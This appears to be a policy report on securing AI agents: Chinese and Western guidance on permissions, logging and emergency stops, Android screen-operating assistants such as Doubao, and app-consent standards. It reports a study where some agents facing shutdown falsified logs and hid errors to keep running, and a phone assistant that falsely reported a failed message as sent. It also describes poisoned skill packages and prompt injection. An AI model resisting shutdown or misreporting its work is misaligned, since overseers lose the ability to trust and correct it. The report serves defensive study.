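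TC260 calls for a security assessment before anyone puts an agent to use. AIIA recommends that a company first establish whether the agent will help staff, serve customers or make business decisions, how much error is tolerable, and whether it acts automatically. The company then examines each of the agent's connections, such as those to the internet, internal systems, databases, outside interfaces and add-ons.

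**Hardening** means closing unnecessary access points and switching off risky functions before the software goes live. AIIA asks providers to restrict network access, check who is connecting, and run the agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. High-risk tools should be off by default. AIIA also warns that when several people share one installation, a person with few rights may be able to use tools that someone else authorized. It recommends separate installations and credentials for different levels of trust.

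**Permission limits in use.** TC260 calls for strict permission controls throughout an agent's life. AIIA recommends starting with few permissions, adding more as the work requires, and keeping an approved list of tools, add-ons, folders and network addresses. Every month or quarter, somebody should review the list and remove idle accounts, expired tokens and unused add-ons. Approvals for high-risk operations should also have an expiry date.

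AIIA defines least privilege by the current task, but most of these measures rely on a list of permissions set at installation and revised occasionally. With a quarterly review, an agent could keep a permission for almost three months after the task that justified it. The June safety guide by Xinhuanet and CAICT comes closer to checking each call, because it recommends a "tool gateway" that the agent's requests must pass through, as 曹 and 向 reported. It also grades assistants from L1, with basic protection, to L5, which should withstand advanced and persistent attacks, so that buyers can match the level to the risk.

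**Retirement.** Under TC260's guidelines, a company that retires an agent must make sure all the agent's data is securely erased. The agent may also have held keys to a language model, a calendar, a chat channel and a customer database, and those keys can still work after it is retired. AIIA therefore asks users to list and revoke them all, then try an old key to check that the system rejects it. Providers should end all background processes and delete the cloud storage.

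AIIA also tells companies to keep important logs for at least six months, which is hard to reconcile with erasing all data. A sensible reading is that companies should erase the agent's working data but keep the record of its actions for a while, though that record can contain much of the same personal information.

### What the cloud companies sell

Tencent helped write AIIA's guide and sells a product that takes largely the same approach. Tencent Cloud's *Enterprise Agent Security Governance* (2026) promotes the company's agent platform, ADP 4.0, which sets separate permissions for the whole company, a workspace and a single application. Agents that write and run code do so in a cloud sandbox. Before a custom skill becomes available across the company, it has to pass a code scan, reviews of its data and network access, a check of the outside software it depends on, and several levels of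 approval.

The skill review is probably the most valuable of these features, judging by a Chinese study of poisoned skills. Researchers hid malicious code in add-on packages for coding agents and made the written instructions look harmless. The attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time across four language models, compared with 11 per cent for simpler attempts, according to aisafetychina (2026), in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from Concordia AI. A scan would miss such a package if it read only the instructions. Scanning the code is more likely to catch it, but someone still has to check whether the code does what the instructions describe.

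Tencent Cloud cites a survey of 107 companies that the news site VentureBeat published in July 2026. Only 30 per cent isolated their riskiest agents in sandboxes, and only 32 per cent gave every agent its own identity. About 54 per cent reported a security incident or a near miss, and two thirds of those were near misses. Tencent has an obvious interest in these figures and calls them directional, but they suggest that many companies do not use these controls. Tencent's platform will not change that by itself, because customers still decide how much to allow. The platform's Chinese edition lets them attach up to 1,000 connectors and tools.

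Alibaba Cloud, Tuya Smart and AsiaInfo are developing layered security frameworks of their own, according to AI Spectrum India.

### TC260's agent study and Framework 3.0

In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page study of agents in general, whereas the warnings about OpenClaw dealt with one product's flaws. The study sorts risks by four abilities (perceiving, planning, remembering and acting), identifies 11 threats and proposes countermeasures for each. Most of it concerns everyday problems such as data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, according to aisafetychina. But TC260 also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI reads as a sign of some concern about losing control.

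TC260 proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one to two years. A basic security framework comes first. The others include standards for security testing, connections between agents, several agents working together, and grading agent applications by risk. Concordia AI sees a shift from one-off warnings to a more systematic approach. That seems right, since the July guidelines and the draft on interaction between agents both fit it. Concordia AI is a member of TC260's AI security group, so it is well informed but not fully independent.

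Grading agents by risk is important for least privilege. Without it, an agent that sorts holiday photos would face the same checks as one that can move money, and people would soon approve everything. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the government issued in Jinan in September, follows the same principle. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview reported by China Daily that the level of risk should determine the level of protection. Version 1.0, issued in 2024, covered the risks of AI and its applications, and version 2.0 added effects on employment and ethics. Version 3.0 pays closer attention to agents because their actions in software now have physical effects.

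Wen also pointed to the framework's call for stronger management of open-source software and supply chains, which had become a practical concern because of OpenClaw and its counterfeit skills. The framework is not mandatory, but Wen thinks regulators may use it as a benchmark. A company that gave its agent far more access than the framework recommends might then have to justify that access after an accident. A mandatory standard on agents that serve the public, which 宜 reported in July, may eventually turn some of this advice into law.

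### Logs, blocking and the emergency stop

An agent limited to least privilege can still misuse the permissions it has. Nearly all of these texts therefore pair permission limits with monitoring, so that someone can notice misuse and stop it.

AIIA considers ordinary logs poorly suited to agents because an agent plans its own steps and works across several systems, each of which records only part of the work. It wants one structured record that covers the user's instruction, the conversation, the tool calls and the operations that followed. OpenAI sets a similar minimum, which covers who started the task, which agent did it, what it did and where, who approved it, and what changed. With such a record, a company can tell whether an agent deleted a file because the user asked, because it misunderstood, or because it followed an instruction in a document it had read.

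Monitoring can also stop an action before it does harm. AIIA asks companies to decide in advance what will trigger an alarm, such as unusual tool calls or outside connections, actions beyond the agent's authority, or sensitive data leaving the company. Wu Hequan told a security conference in July that responding to incidents one at a time is always slightly too late, and called for early warning and for blocking during an attack, according to 经济日报. Wu was talking mainly about attacks by groups of agents, but his point also applies to agents that cause harm by mistake, because they act just as fast.

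Microsoft is developing "Guardian Agents" that watch other agents and restrict their access when they behave riskily, as Pogorelec reported in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026). Chinese researchers are working on similar tools. Shanghai AI Lab's AgentDoG flags unsafe behaviour and explains where the risk came from. AIR, from Tianjin University, detects an incident, guides the agent through the repair and writes a new rule to prevent similar failures, with success rates above 90 per cent in its developers' tests. A monitor that is itself a language model can also be mistaken or manipulated, so OpenAI advises never relying on one alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

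AIR also works through the agent's own tools, so it relies on the agent to cooperate. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models in situations where only a harmful action would complete the task. Eight misbehaved in more than 65 per cent of cases. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The researchers designed the tests to force these dilemmas, so the figures don't measure how often an office agent would misbehave. But the results are a strong reason to store logs where the agent cannot change them. AIIA asks for protection against tampering, and OpenAI includes tampering with safeguards and audit records among the failures companies should test for.

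An emergency stop has to both end the agent's task and revoke its tokens, because a token may stay valid at another service after the task ends, and revoking it does not halt work already under way. OpenAI therefore treats stopping and revoking as separate operations. AIIA likewise wants a designated security administrator who can shut down the agent, disable its credentials and isolate the machine it runs on, in an order settled in advance. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of its technical standard for public agencies, adds rollback, or restoring the last state known to be safe.

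### Tidying a mailbox

Suppose a sales manager asks the office agent to tidy her mailbox, meaning that it should move her newsletters to a separate folder. At installation, the administrator gave the agent permission to read, move, send and delete messages. The agent takes "tidy" to mean keeping nothing older than a year and starts deleting the old messages, which include a signed contract.

This is a realistic mistake. The university notice that mentioned the 340,000 installations warns that OpenClaw may misread an instruction and permanently delete e-mails, especially when it runs on a small or outdated model.

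The list from installation doesn't protect her, because it allows deletion. A limit for this task would let the agent read and move messages but not delete or send them. That limit is hard to set because someone, or more likely some software, has to derive it from the word "tidy", and many people would say tidying includes throwing things away. The safest solution is to start with the narrow reading and make the agent ask for more permissions.

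A good assessment under TC260's guidelines should have found the problem earlier. OpenAI has a useful term, "maximum completed effect", for the worst thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision. For an agent that can delete email, this is the loss of the whole mailbox, but if the agent can neither delete nor send, the worst result is a lot of messages in the wrong folders.

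AIIA's guide would require a person to confirm the deletion of "important files", but it leaves each company to draw up its own list of high-risk operations. The manager is therefore protected against losing a two-year-old e-mail only if someone thought to include e-mail on that list. The software association's standard from October 2025 is clearer because it rules out permanent deletion, but it may not cover an agent on the office server.

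OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a mail server could move every message an agent deletes to the bin and keep it there for thirty days. This safeguard works even if the agent misunderstands the request or the monitoring fails.

The right to send email is the less obvious danger. It means a prompt injection in one of the messages could leak the customer list, just as the calendar invitation leaked the contacts. OpenAI singles out the combination of reading sensitive data and sending to outsiders, and recommends testing permissions together as well as individually. Tidying a mailbox doesn't require sending anything, so the right to send should be off during the task.

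If the manager notices after the agent has deleted 2,000 messages, the emergency stop saves the rest but doesn't restore the deleted ones. To restore them, she needs the bin and a log of which messages the agent removed. The log doesn't need to include their text.

### OpenAI and the Western agencies

In spring 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies published guidance for organizations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Cybersecurity authorities issue joint guidance on the adoption of agentic AI systems* (2026). The agencies call for strict, continuing management of privileges and for "centralized policy decision points for each action", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. This is least privilege with a check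 at each call. In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to use sandboxes, oversight and tight access controls, as Mascellino reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The Australian government's standard covers retirement on a separate page, *Decommission*.

| | AIIA, April 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 | Western government guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
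| Extent of access | Few permissions at first, more as needed; review every month or quarter | Only what the task needs and only while it lasts; review after any significant change | Strict, continuing privilege management (joint guidance) |
| Use of tools | Approved list, with high-risk tools off by default | A connection to a tool does not permit everything the tool can do; new functions stay blocked until someone reviews them | A policy decision for each action (joint guidance) |
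| Isolation | Sandbox and restricted folders | Limits on files, network and processes | Sandboxing (UK) |
| Emergency stop | Stop the agent, disable credentials, isolate the machine | Stop and revoke separately, then check work already passed on | Kill switches and rollback (Australia) |
| Retirement | Revoke and test credentials, erase data, keep important logs for six months | Temporary authority expires when the task ends | Shut down each agent and deal with its data, memory, tools and logs (Australia) |

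The two sides agree on most measures and differ more on timing. AIIA relies mainly on lists and regular reviews, while OpenAI and the joint guidance put more weight on decisions made during the task. This is partly because they were written for different readers. AIIA was writing for people who had just installed a powerful free program, often with the default settings, and a small company could work through much of its checklist without buying anything. OpenAI assumes that readers have a security team, an identity management system, and gateways that can issue a short-lived credential for each task. OpenAI's approach better suits how agents behave, but fewer organizations can carry it out.

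AIIA is more specific than OpenAI's guide about time limits and providers' duties to their customers. It sets the six-month minimum for keeping logs, while OpenAI's guide lists what a log should contain but not how long to keep it. AIIA also expects providers to commit to deadlines for fixing flaws and to report vulnerabilities promptly to a database run by MIIT. OpenAI's guide has no comparable duty to report to a government.

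Chinese authorities also address private individuals, in both TC260's July guidelines and the March advice on OpenClaw, whereas OpenAI and the joint guidance address organizations. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer in China has official instructions for every stage, including retiring it. But AIIA holds individual users directly responsible for the consequences of how they use an agent, and few home users have an administrator to check their settings.

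## Agents that read the screen and tap for the user

A phone assistant can order a car in two ways. If the ride-hailing company offers an API, an interface made for other programs, the assistant sends it the pick-up point and destination and gets back a fare. Otherwise, the assistant can open the company's app, look at the screen and tap the buttons, as the user would. An assistant that works the second way is a screen-operating agent, which engineers call a GUI (graphical user interface) agent.

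An API lets an app's owner choose which functions and data to offer assistants. A transport company, for example, might let them request a fare but not look up past journeys, and it can close the API altogether. An assistant that reads the screen and taps for the user needs no cooperation from the owner, so it can work with thousands of apps as soon as it launches.

Wu Tongning, deputy head of CAICT's AI institute, told a forum that the screen route suits markets where few companies open their interfaces, while APIs are safer and make it easier to trace who is responsible (环球时报, *“端侧智能体”将走向何方*, 2026). Chinese companies use both routes. Large American companies seldom use the screen route on phones, though on computers OpenAI and Anthropic both offer agents that work from screenshots.

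China's app market helps to explain the difference. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes how "superapps" such as WeChat and Alipay each offer a wide range of services but share little with one another. Google's services are blocked, so every phone maker also has its own app store, cloud and assistant. In March 2026 the map service Gaode supported the Model Context Protocol, but Meituan did not. An assistant that relied on that protocol could have found the way to a restaurant but could not have ordered a meal from Meituan.

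### From screenshot to tap

Suppose the woman with the train to catch asks for her car, and the ride-hailing company offers no API. A screen-operating agent would go through roughly these steps:

1. It opens the ride-hailing app. ByteDance's Doubao assistant can do this on a virtual display, a second screen that the user doesn't see, so she can keep using her phone.
2. It takes a screenshot.
3. It sends the image to a model that can interpret pictures as well as text. The model identifies the destination box, the map and the order button.
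4. The model chooses one action, such as tapping the destination box, and works out where on the screen to do it.
5. The phone simulates a tap at that point. The app receives it as if a finger had touched the glass.
6. The agent takes another screenshot to see what happened, and starts again from step 3 until the car is on its way or it needs the user.

Agents that read the screen and tap for the user are slow. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University study, timed the Doubao assistant on routine tasks such as setting alarms and booking tickets. The assistant took 441 seconds on average in its standard mode and 513 seconds in a mode that reasons more.

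The screen can also change between the screenshot and the tap. In one test, the assistant had to pick a Bluetooth device from a list that kept refreshing, and it waited indefinitely for the refreshing to stop. In another, the researchers asked it to send a text message from a phone without a SIM card. The assistant reported success, although the screen clearly showed that sending had failed. An API would normally have returned an error code.

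A more basic problem is that a screenshot contains everything on the screen, so an agent that needs only the fare may also receive a message from the user's bank, or from a friend who never agreed to let an agent read it. Android permissions can give an app access to the calendar without the photos, but they offer no comparable way to show an agent only the fare.

### Two permissions that are easy to confuse

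On Android, an agent usually uses either the accessibility service or a system permission called INJECT_EVENTS to tap the screen. Both let software press buttons in other companies' apps, but different people control each method.

| | Accessibility service | INJECT_EVENTS |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The user, through a switch in the settings, although some phone makers have turned it on in advance | The phone maker, by signing the software with its own system key |
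| Who can get it | Any app that can persuade the user | Only software that the maker treats as part of the system |
| What it allows | Reading the text and buttons on the screen, and operating them | Simulated taps and other input in any app; reading the screen takes further permissions |
| How the user withdraws it | By turning the switch off, if the maker has left it accessible | Android offers no switch, so it depends on what the maker provides |

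The lawyer Yang Zijiang told 韩 (2025), in *便捷背后存在信息泄露风险，手机智能助手应该怎么用？*, that the accessibility service, once on, exposes chats, addresses and even passwords the user types. Yang added that before phone assistants, the service's main use apart from helping disabled people was in trojans and cheating software. Many apps therefore treat automated taps as a sign of malware, whoever is behind them.

INJECT_EVENTS is harder to get. The phone maker has to sign the software with its private key, and the system then treats that software as part of itself, as 第一财经 explained in its test of the second Doubao phone. An answer on Volcengine's developer site, *Android中InjectInputEvent方法的使用*, advises ordinary developers to use the accessibility service instead, because that needs only the user's consent.

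Sacks describes INJECT_EVENTS as the permission that lets an agent both read the screen and tap. The Tsinghua researchers list separate permissions for capturing the screen, which fits how Android works. A rule that banned only simulated taps would therefore still let an agent see everything the user does on screen.

Each permission is safer in some respects. A criminal can trick someone into turning on the accessibility service but cannot easily get the phone maker's signing key needed for INJECT_EVENTS. However, the user can normally turn the accessibility service off, whereas with INJECT_EVENTS she has to trust the manufacturer and any partner it has given access.

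### What the Doubao assistant does with the screen

The first Doubao phone, the Nubia M153, went on sale in December 2025 as a technical preview. ZTE, which owns the Nubia brand, had given ByteDance its system-level permissions, according to *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025), a newspaper report from that month. Owners signed in to the phone with a Doubao account rather than one from the manufacturer.

The Tsinghua researchers found three main components. One could draw over other apps and read stored files. Another could record audio, read protected settings and list every installed app. The third, called AutoAction, captured the screen, simulated taps and ran apps on the virtual display. Zou and colleagues call this combination "God Mode", because anyone who took over the assistant would control almost the whole phone.

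ByteDance built limits into the assistant, which refused to transfer money or delete emails in the Tsinghua tests. The company also removed the assistant's access to banking and messaging apps. Apps can mark a page as secure, and in practice this blocked the assistant's screenshots, even though its permissions included capturing secure video output.

The phone performed the taps itself, but for each step of a task it uploaded an image of the screen for a model in the cloud to interpret. ByteDance's servers did not store these images or use them for training, according to Sacks, who cites an industry expert in the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. The expert added that data from a new task overwrites the earlier data, which suggests that some data does remain for a while. A "global memory" of the user's preferences, such as iced coffee without sugar, stayed on the device and was off by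 default. ByteDance said it used INJECT_EVENTS only with the user's explicit consent.

Users had reason to ask for more detail. In a video that spread widely in China, the owner of a Doubao phone found their bank balance on other devices logged in to the same account. This could happen even if ByteDance deleted every screenshot, because the balance might have appeared in an answer that then synced to the other devices.

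ByteDance also published a white paper on privacy. According to Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), it describes trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor) and encryption that continues while the cloud is working on the data. Phala sells this kind of technology and writes about it favorably. Such protection makes it harder for outsiders, and perhaps for ByteDance's own staff, to look at the screenshots, but it doesn't reduce the information they contain.

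The consumer version followed in September 2026 on the Nubia NaviX Ultra, with phone operation still labelled a beta feature (董, *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择*, 2026). The assistant can also search photos, text messages, notes and contacts on the device once the user agrees (爱范儿, *新“豆包手机”发布，手机终于要自己干活了*, 2026). Nubia told 霞光AI实验室 that owners of both models can tap the status bar at any time to see each step the assistant has taken (*豆包二代Agent手机首发，你会尝试吗？*, 2026). This helps users catch a mistake as it happens, but it may be weaker as evidence after a dispute, because the Tsinghua researchers found that current assistants often keep such records only briefly or in plain text that other software could alter.

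智东西's *5999元，努比亚“二代豆包手机”首发深度体验，Agent Phone成了？* (2026) reports that most phone operations on the new model still work by simulated taps, and that Nubia puts the success rate at over 80 per cent. ByteDance acknowledged at the launch that the technology needed work, including on reliability, according to 智东西's *豆包手机助手正式版突然官宣，跨App办事能力暴涨，努比亚新机首发* (2026).

The new phone also shows how the two routes can mix. When a 第一财经 reporter asked for a car, the assistant ordered it from Caocao, a ride-hailing company that had agreed to work with ByteDance. The reporter logged in to Caocao and chose the car inside the Doubao app, so the booking probably went through an interface that Caocao provides.

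### The test of six phones

The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a think tank that belongs to a Chinese media group, studied how phone assistants used the accessibility service. It tested six smartphones with AI agents and interviewed phone makers, engineers and legal scholars. Sacks summarizes the results.

The phone is supposed to notify users and ask for their consent before it turns on the accessibility service, and to give them a switch to see and change the setting afterwards. In the test, the assistants turned on the accessibility permission without notifying the user. They could then read everything on the screen, including bank card passwords and chat logs, and could tap, long-press and swipe. The researchers called the situation "rather chaotic".

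Some of the phones turned the permission off again after a task, but others turned it on to order a car through the Didi app and then left it on, which is a clear breach of least privilege. Sacks does not say which phones did which, or how many, so buyers cannot use the test to decide which phone to avoid.

Two reports from spring 2025 make the findings more credible. 韩 tried several assistants and found that some asked the user to turn on the accessibility service, some had it on by default, and some offered no way to turn it off. *手机越“懂”你，隐私越透明？* (王, 2025) quoted a security researcher who also said that some agents turned the service on without the user's knowledge. Six phones and two reports are too few to show how common the practice was across the market, but it seems unlikely that one careless manufacturer was responsible for all of it.

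### What T/SIA 050-2025 asks of operating systems

The software association's standard from April 2025 deals with these practices directly. Clause 8 of T/SIA 050-2025 sets four requirements for operating systems:

- **Activation.** The system must have the user's explicit authorization before it gives an agent the accessibility permission. It may not turn the permission on by default when an agent comes preinstalled or when the user first installs one, and it may not force or lure the user into agreeing.
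- **Withdrawal.** A clear settings page must show every app that requests the permission, and users must be able to check it, grant it and withdraw it at any time.
- **Purpose.** The permission is only for disabled people and others who need special assistance. Using it improperly to read the screen or simulate taps is not allowed.
- **System privileges.** The operating system may not use its own, higher permissions to take data from a third-party app or call its functions before that app has agreed.

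The first requirement would rule out what the Nanfang researchers found when the assistants turned the permission on. It is less clear whether the clause covers the phones that left the permission on after a Didi ride, because it gives users the right to withdraw the permission but doesn't require the system to withdraw it when a task ends. A well-designed page for changing the setting does little for users who have forgotten about it.

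The requirement about purpose is the most far-reaching. Many of the assistants then on sale relied on the accessibility service, and most of their users had no disability. Read literally, the clause would have prohibited these assistants from working that way. This is a serious objection, because companies tend to ignore a rule that outlaws ordinary products overnight, and they may ignore its sensible parts too.

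The text leaves some room for a milder reading. Clause 7 requires agents that use the accessibility service to state in their privacy policies why and when they use it and how they handle data, and to keep to the stated purpose. That would be an odd requirement if the drafters wanted almost no agents to use the service. "Others who need special assistance" is also undefined. It clearly covers an elderly man who cannot read small print, and a company might try to stretch it to someone who is driving. But it is hard to read the phrase as covering a healthy commuter who simply finds talking quicker than tapping.

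A better answer to the objection is that the clause prohibits only a method, so a manufacturer could keep its assistant and connect it to apps through APIs. But few of the important apps offered APIs in 2025, so an assistant that complied could have done much less.

Manufacturers kept developing phone agents. ByteDance and ZTE used system-level permissions, which avoided the accessibility service but conflicted with the fourth requirement, because the first Doubao phone operated apps whose owners had not agreed. Zou and colleagues put Honor's assistant YOYO in the same technical group. According to 第一财经, Honor released a version in September 2026 that can carry out tasks of more than 100 steps, and Huawei integrated its assistant more deeply into the new version of its operating system. The AI company StepFun chose to cooperate with app owners and made agreements with Meituan, Alipay and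 Didi, although its phone had not reached mass production by then.

It is hard to find a change that clearly came from the standard, and pressure from the apps seems to have mattered more. After large apps blocked the first Doubao phone, ByteDance introduced a procedure that lets app owners refuse screen operation. *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列* (杨, 2026) reports that 155 apps had done so by mid-October 2026. The change also affected phones already sold. *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫, 2026) reports that from 14 September, owners of the original model could no longer have the assistant order rides or food by tapping through other companies' apps.

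### The Tsinghua proposal

Zou and colleagues think better models will not make screen-operating agents secure, because the weakness is in the screen itself. They chose the Doubao assistant because it was among the most capable on the market, and they stress that they do not consider it uniquely insecure. They ran their tests before February 2026, so the results apply to the assistant's first version.

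An app cannot distinguish an agent's taps from a person's, so its developer has to choose between blocking helpful assistants and letting in malware. The agent also cannot reliably identify apps, because it recognizes them by their names and icons and does not check the developer's digital signature. In the tests, it opened counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail.

The assistant also mixed the user's instructions with text it found on the screen, which left it open to prompt injection. Its permissions stayed the same for every task, so it could press any button and open any web address even when it only had to summarize a page.

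Their alternative, Aura, is a design for an operating system that divides the work among three kinds of software:

1. A system agent talks to the user and plans the task. It cannot operate other companies' apps.
2. Each app has its own agent, which runs in isolation and receives only the details it needs. For a car, these would be the pick-up point and the destination.
3. An "agent kernel", a protected part of the operating system, sits between them and checks every message. If the phone cannot verify at start-up that the kernel is genuine, agents do not run at all.

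Every agent has an identity card signed by a central registry. The card contains an identifier for the developer, the app and the user, a cryptographic key, and a maximum set of permissions, written S_max. An agent may have fewer permissions than S_max during a task, but never more. A booking agent without access to notifications therefore cannot read or leak them, whatever is on the screen.

The kernel also removes sensitive details from incoming text, tracks where data came from, and compares the plan with the user's request. It pauses high-impact actions for a further check and keeps an encrypted log on the device.

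The researchers compared Aura with both modes of the Doubao assistant on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, an existing set of tests for phone agents. They used 35 routine tasks to measure usefulness and 45 risky ones to see whether the agents would do something harmful.

| | Doubao, standard | Doubao, more reasoning | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks completed | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |
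| Risky tasks in which the agent did the harmful thing | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
| Average time per routine task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |

These differences are large, but the comparison was unfair. The Doubao assistant worked on a real product with real screens, while Aura ran on a simulated phone with mock APIs that the researchers had built for it. Aura also used a different model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The results show that an agent does well when every app provides a clean interface, but measuring how much of the improvement came from the kernel would have required testing the same model and APIs without it.

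The figures on harm also need care, because many of the risky tasks have little to do with permissions. Both Doubao modes resisted prompt injection in all ten of the benchmark's tasks that tested it. They failed only in the other 35 risky tasks, many of which the agent should have refused on ethical grounds, such as posting a comment in support of hate speech. The 13 tasks on private information are more relevant to permissions. The standard mode failed seven of them and the other mode failed five. In one, the user asked the assistant to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a warning not to send it. The assistant sent the passcode anyway, whereas Aura's kernel compared the message with the warning and blocked it.

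Aura made mistakes too. It once repeated the same call until time ran out, and once its checker blocked a harmless action.

The bigger obstacle is commercial, because Aura needs the owner of every app to supply an agent or an interface. Screen-operating agents exist because apps lack such interfaces. Zou and colleagues hope that apps will compete for requests from assistants as they now compete for people's attention. That could work for a small ride-hailing company that wants more customers, but Taobao earns money when people browse, so it has much less reason to let an assistant go straight to the cheapest pair of shoes.

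### How Google, Apple and Samsung let agents in

Sacks reports that the Galaxy S26 mainly uses API access granted by the top 200 apps in Samsung's store, and that in March 2026 Samsung was still developing a fallback that reads the screen and taps. The Doubao assistant started by operating the screen and turned to agreements with app owners later.

Google and Apple both give developers a standard way to let assistants use their apps. Google's AppFunctions, introduced with Android 16, lets a developer list functions that an authorized assistant may call, such as creating a note. Apple's App Intents does a similar job for Siri and other parts of Apple's system. In both cases the developer decides what to offer, so an assistant that uses only these functions doesn't need access to the rest of the app.

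Apple's iPhone software gives ordinary apps no general way to tap inside other apps, so an outside developer cannot build an assistant like Doubao's for the iPhone. Android, by contrast, has the accessibility service and the INJECT_EVENTS permission in every country. According to Sacks, no rule prevents other phone makers from giving an AI agent the same system permission that ZTE gave ByteDance. Samsung's preference for APIs is therefore a business decision that it could change.

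The American frameworks come close to meeting T/SIA 050-2025, since an assistant can call a function only if the app's owner has made it available. They enforce this through software that developers must use if they want the feature, whereas the Chinese association can only recommend it. But the frameworks also give Google and Apple some control over which assistants may call those functions. A start-up with a better assistant might have permission from every app owner and still need approval from a company that sells a competing assistant.

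## Whether the app's owner must also consent

Assistants that use Google's or Apple's frameworks have the app owner's agreement from the start, while those that operate an app by tapping its screen can work without it. Chinese standards, companies and lawyers disagree about whether assistants may operate an app without its owner's agreement.

Dual authorization (双重授权) requires both the app's owner and the user to consent before an agent operates the app. Clause 7(b) of T/SIA 050-2025, the China Software Industry Association's *Security Requirements for Accessibility of Mobile Internet Services* (2025), puts the app's authorization first and the user's second. If a ride-hailing company refuses, the agent may not order a car through its app, even if the user asks for one.

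The user decides what happens to her account, money and messages, while the owner decides whether this agent may use the service at all. The clause doesn't specify how an owner gives its authorization. It could be a signed contract, a published interface or a setting inside the app, and it might cover one task or every task from then on. ByteDance's procedure for refusing screen operation, which 155 apps had used by mid-October 2026, seems to treat an owner's silence as consent, whereas Clause 7(b) requires the owner to agree first.

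An app's ordinary security checks are not a form of authorization. A bank's app may log a customer out because the phone is running unfamiliar software with high privileges. The check is meant to detect signs of fraud, and the bank may not have considered whether to admit that particular assistant. Passing the check therefore doesn't give an agent the bank's authorization, and the bank might be willing to work with the company behind an agent that fails.

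T/SIA 050-2025 also lets apps refuse "unreasonable operations" to protect users (clause 9(a)). So even after admitting an agent, an app's owner could stop it from, say, downloading a customer's entire order history to answer a question about one parcel. The association doesn't define "unreasonable", so the owner would presumably decide what counts as unreasonable.

### Two standards, six months apart

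In October 2025 the same association, the China Software Industry Association, took the opposite position in its standard T/SIA 065-2025, *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent*.

| | T/SIA 050-2025 (April) | T/SIA 065-2025 (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Consent needed | The app's, then the user's | The user's; apps should not demand extra authorization |
| Agents covered | Those that reach apps through system permissions such as the accessibility service | Those from device makers or app companies that work with third-party apps on phones, computers and wearables |
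| Addressed to | Everyone who provides technology or products that access mobile internet services | Companies that design, develop or operate agents |
| Main drafters | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, companies from the China Unicom and China Telecom groups, other research institutions | Universities, software companies and more than 30 regional software associations |

One could try to reconcile them by reading the October text narrowly. It says apps should not demand extra authorization in a way that hinders the user's control ("妨碍用户自主可控"). On that reading, an app could still insist on approving agents as long as the user could freely start and stop an approved one.

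The wording makes this reading hard to accept. Clause 5.3(b) of the October standard begins almost exactly like clause 7(b) of the April standard, describing an agent that identifies the user's intent and carries out tasks through a third-party app. The April clause required such an agent to follow the principle of dual authorization, whereas the October clause requires it to "strictly" follow the principle of user control. The October clause appears to be the April sentence with the principle replaced.

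It is less clear who wanted the change. Chen Naiyue, Chen Bo and Wang Xiaohua are among the main drafters of both texts. The state telecoms groups dropped out after April and the regional associations joined, but neither text's list of drafters includes Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance or a phone maker. Some of those companies may have had influence through the associations, though the lists don't show it.

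The standards' different scopes reduce the conflict a little. An assistant that uses only APIs falls under the October standard alone, though the app's owner still controls the API, whatever a standard recommends. But the Doubao phone assistant fits both definitions because it used system permissions and worked with third-party apps on a phone. ByteDance could therefore cite the October standard in its defence, and Tencent could cite the April one.

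Another weakness of the October standard is that it applies to companies that make and run agents, yet its sentence on extra authorization sets a requirement for other companies' apps. An agent developer that adopts the standard cannot make WeChat comply with it. The April rule is easier to follow because the developer that adopts it is the one that must ask for permission.

### The Doubao phone in December 2025

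ZTE launched the Nubia M153 with ByteDance's assistant on 1 December 2025, initially selling it only to developers and people in the industry. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) report in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* that problems began within days. When users told the assistant to use WeChat, they saw a message about an abnormal login environment, and WeChat logged them out. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers to switch the assistant off before continuing. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its payments arm Alipay also blocked the phone, according to Sacks.

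WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action against the assistant, but that the assistant's behaviour might have triggered WeChat's security controls. ByteDance replied on 3 December that it was not hacking anybody and that the assistant would not make payments or verify the user's identity.

ByteDance also retreated, switching off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat on the same day. Two days later it announced further limits on financial apps, some games, and tasks that earn rewards inside apps. Many Chinese apps pay people small sums for checking in every day or watching videos, and an agent could collect this money without anyone seeing an advertisement.

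Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, was surprised by how quickly this happened. In a comment published by the university, he said he was also surprised that ZTE had granted such permissions without the consent of the apps' developers.

On the day of the launch, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, a Chinese industry body, published guidelines on agent interaction. The guidelines prohibit agents from simulating user behaviour to get around third-party apps' verification measures. This rule is narrower than dual authorization, because an agent that taps through an app with no such measures would comply even if the app's owner did not know about the agent. The committee also acknowledged that a robust system of dual authorization would take time to build, according to Li and colleagues. So in December 2025, an assistant's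 developer that wanted to respect dual authorization would have had to negotiate with each app's owner separately.

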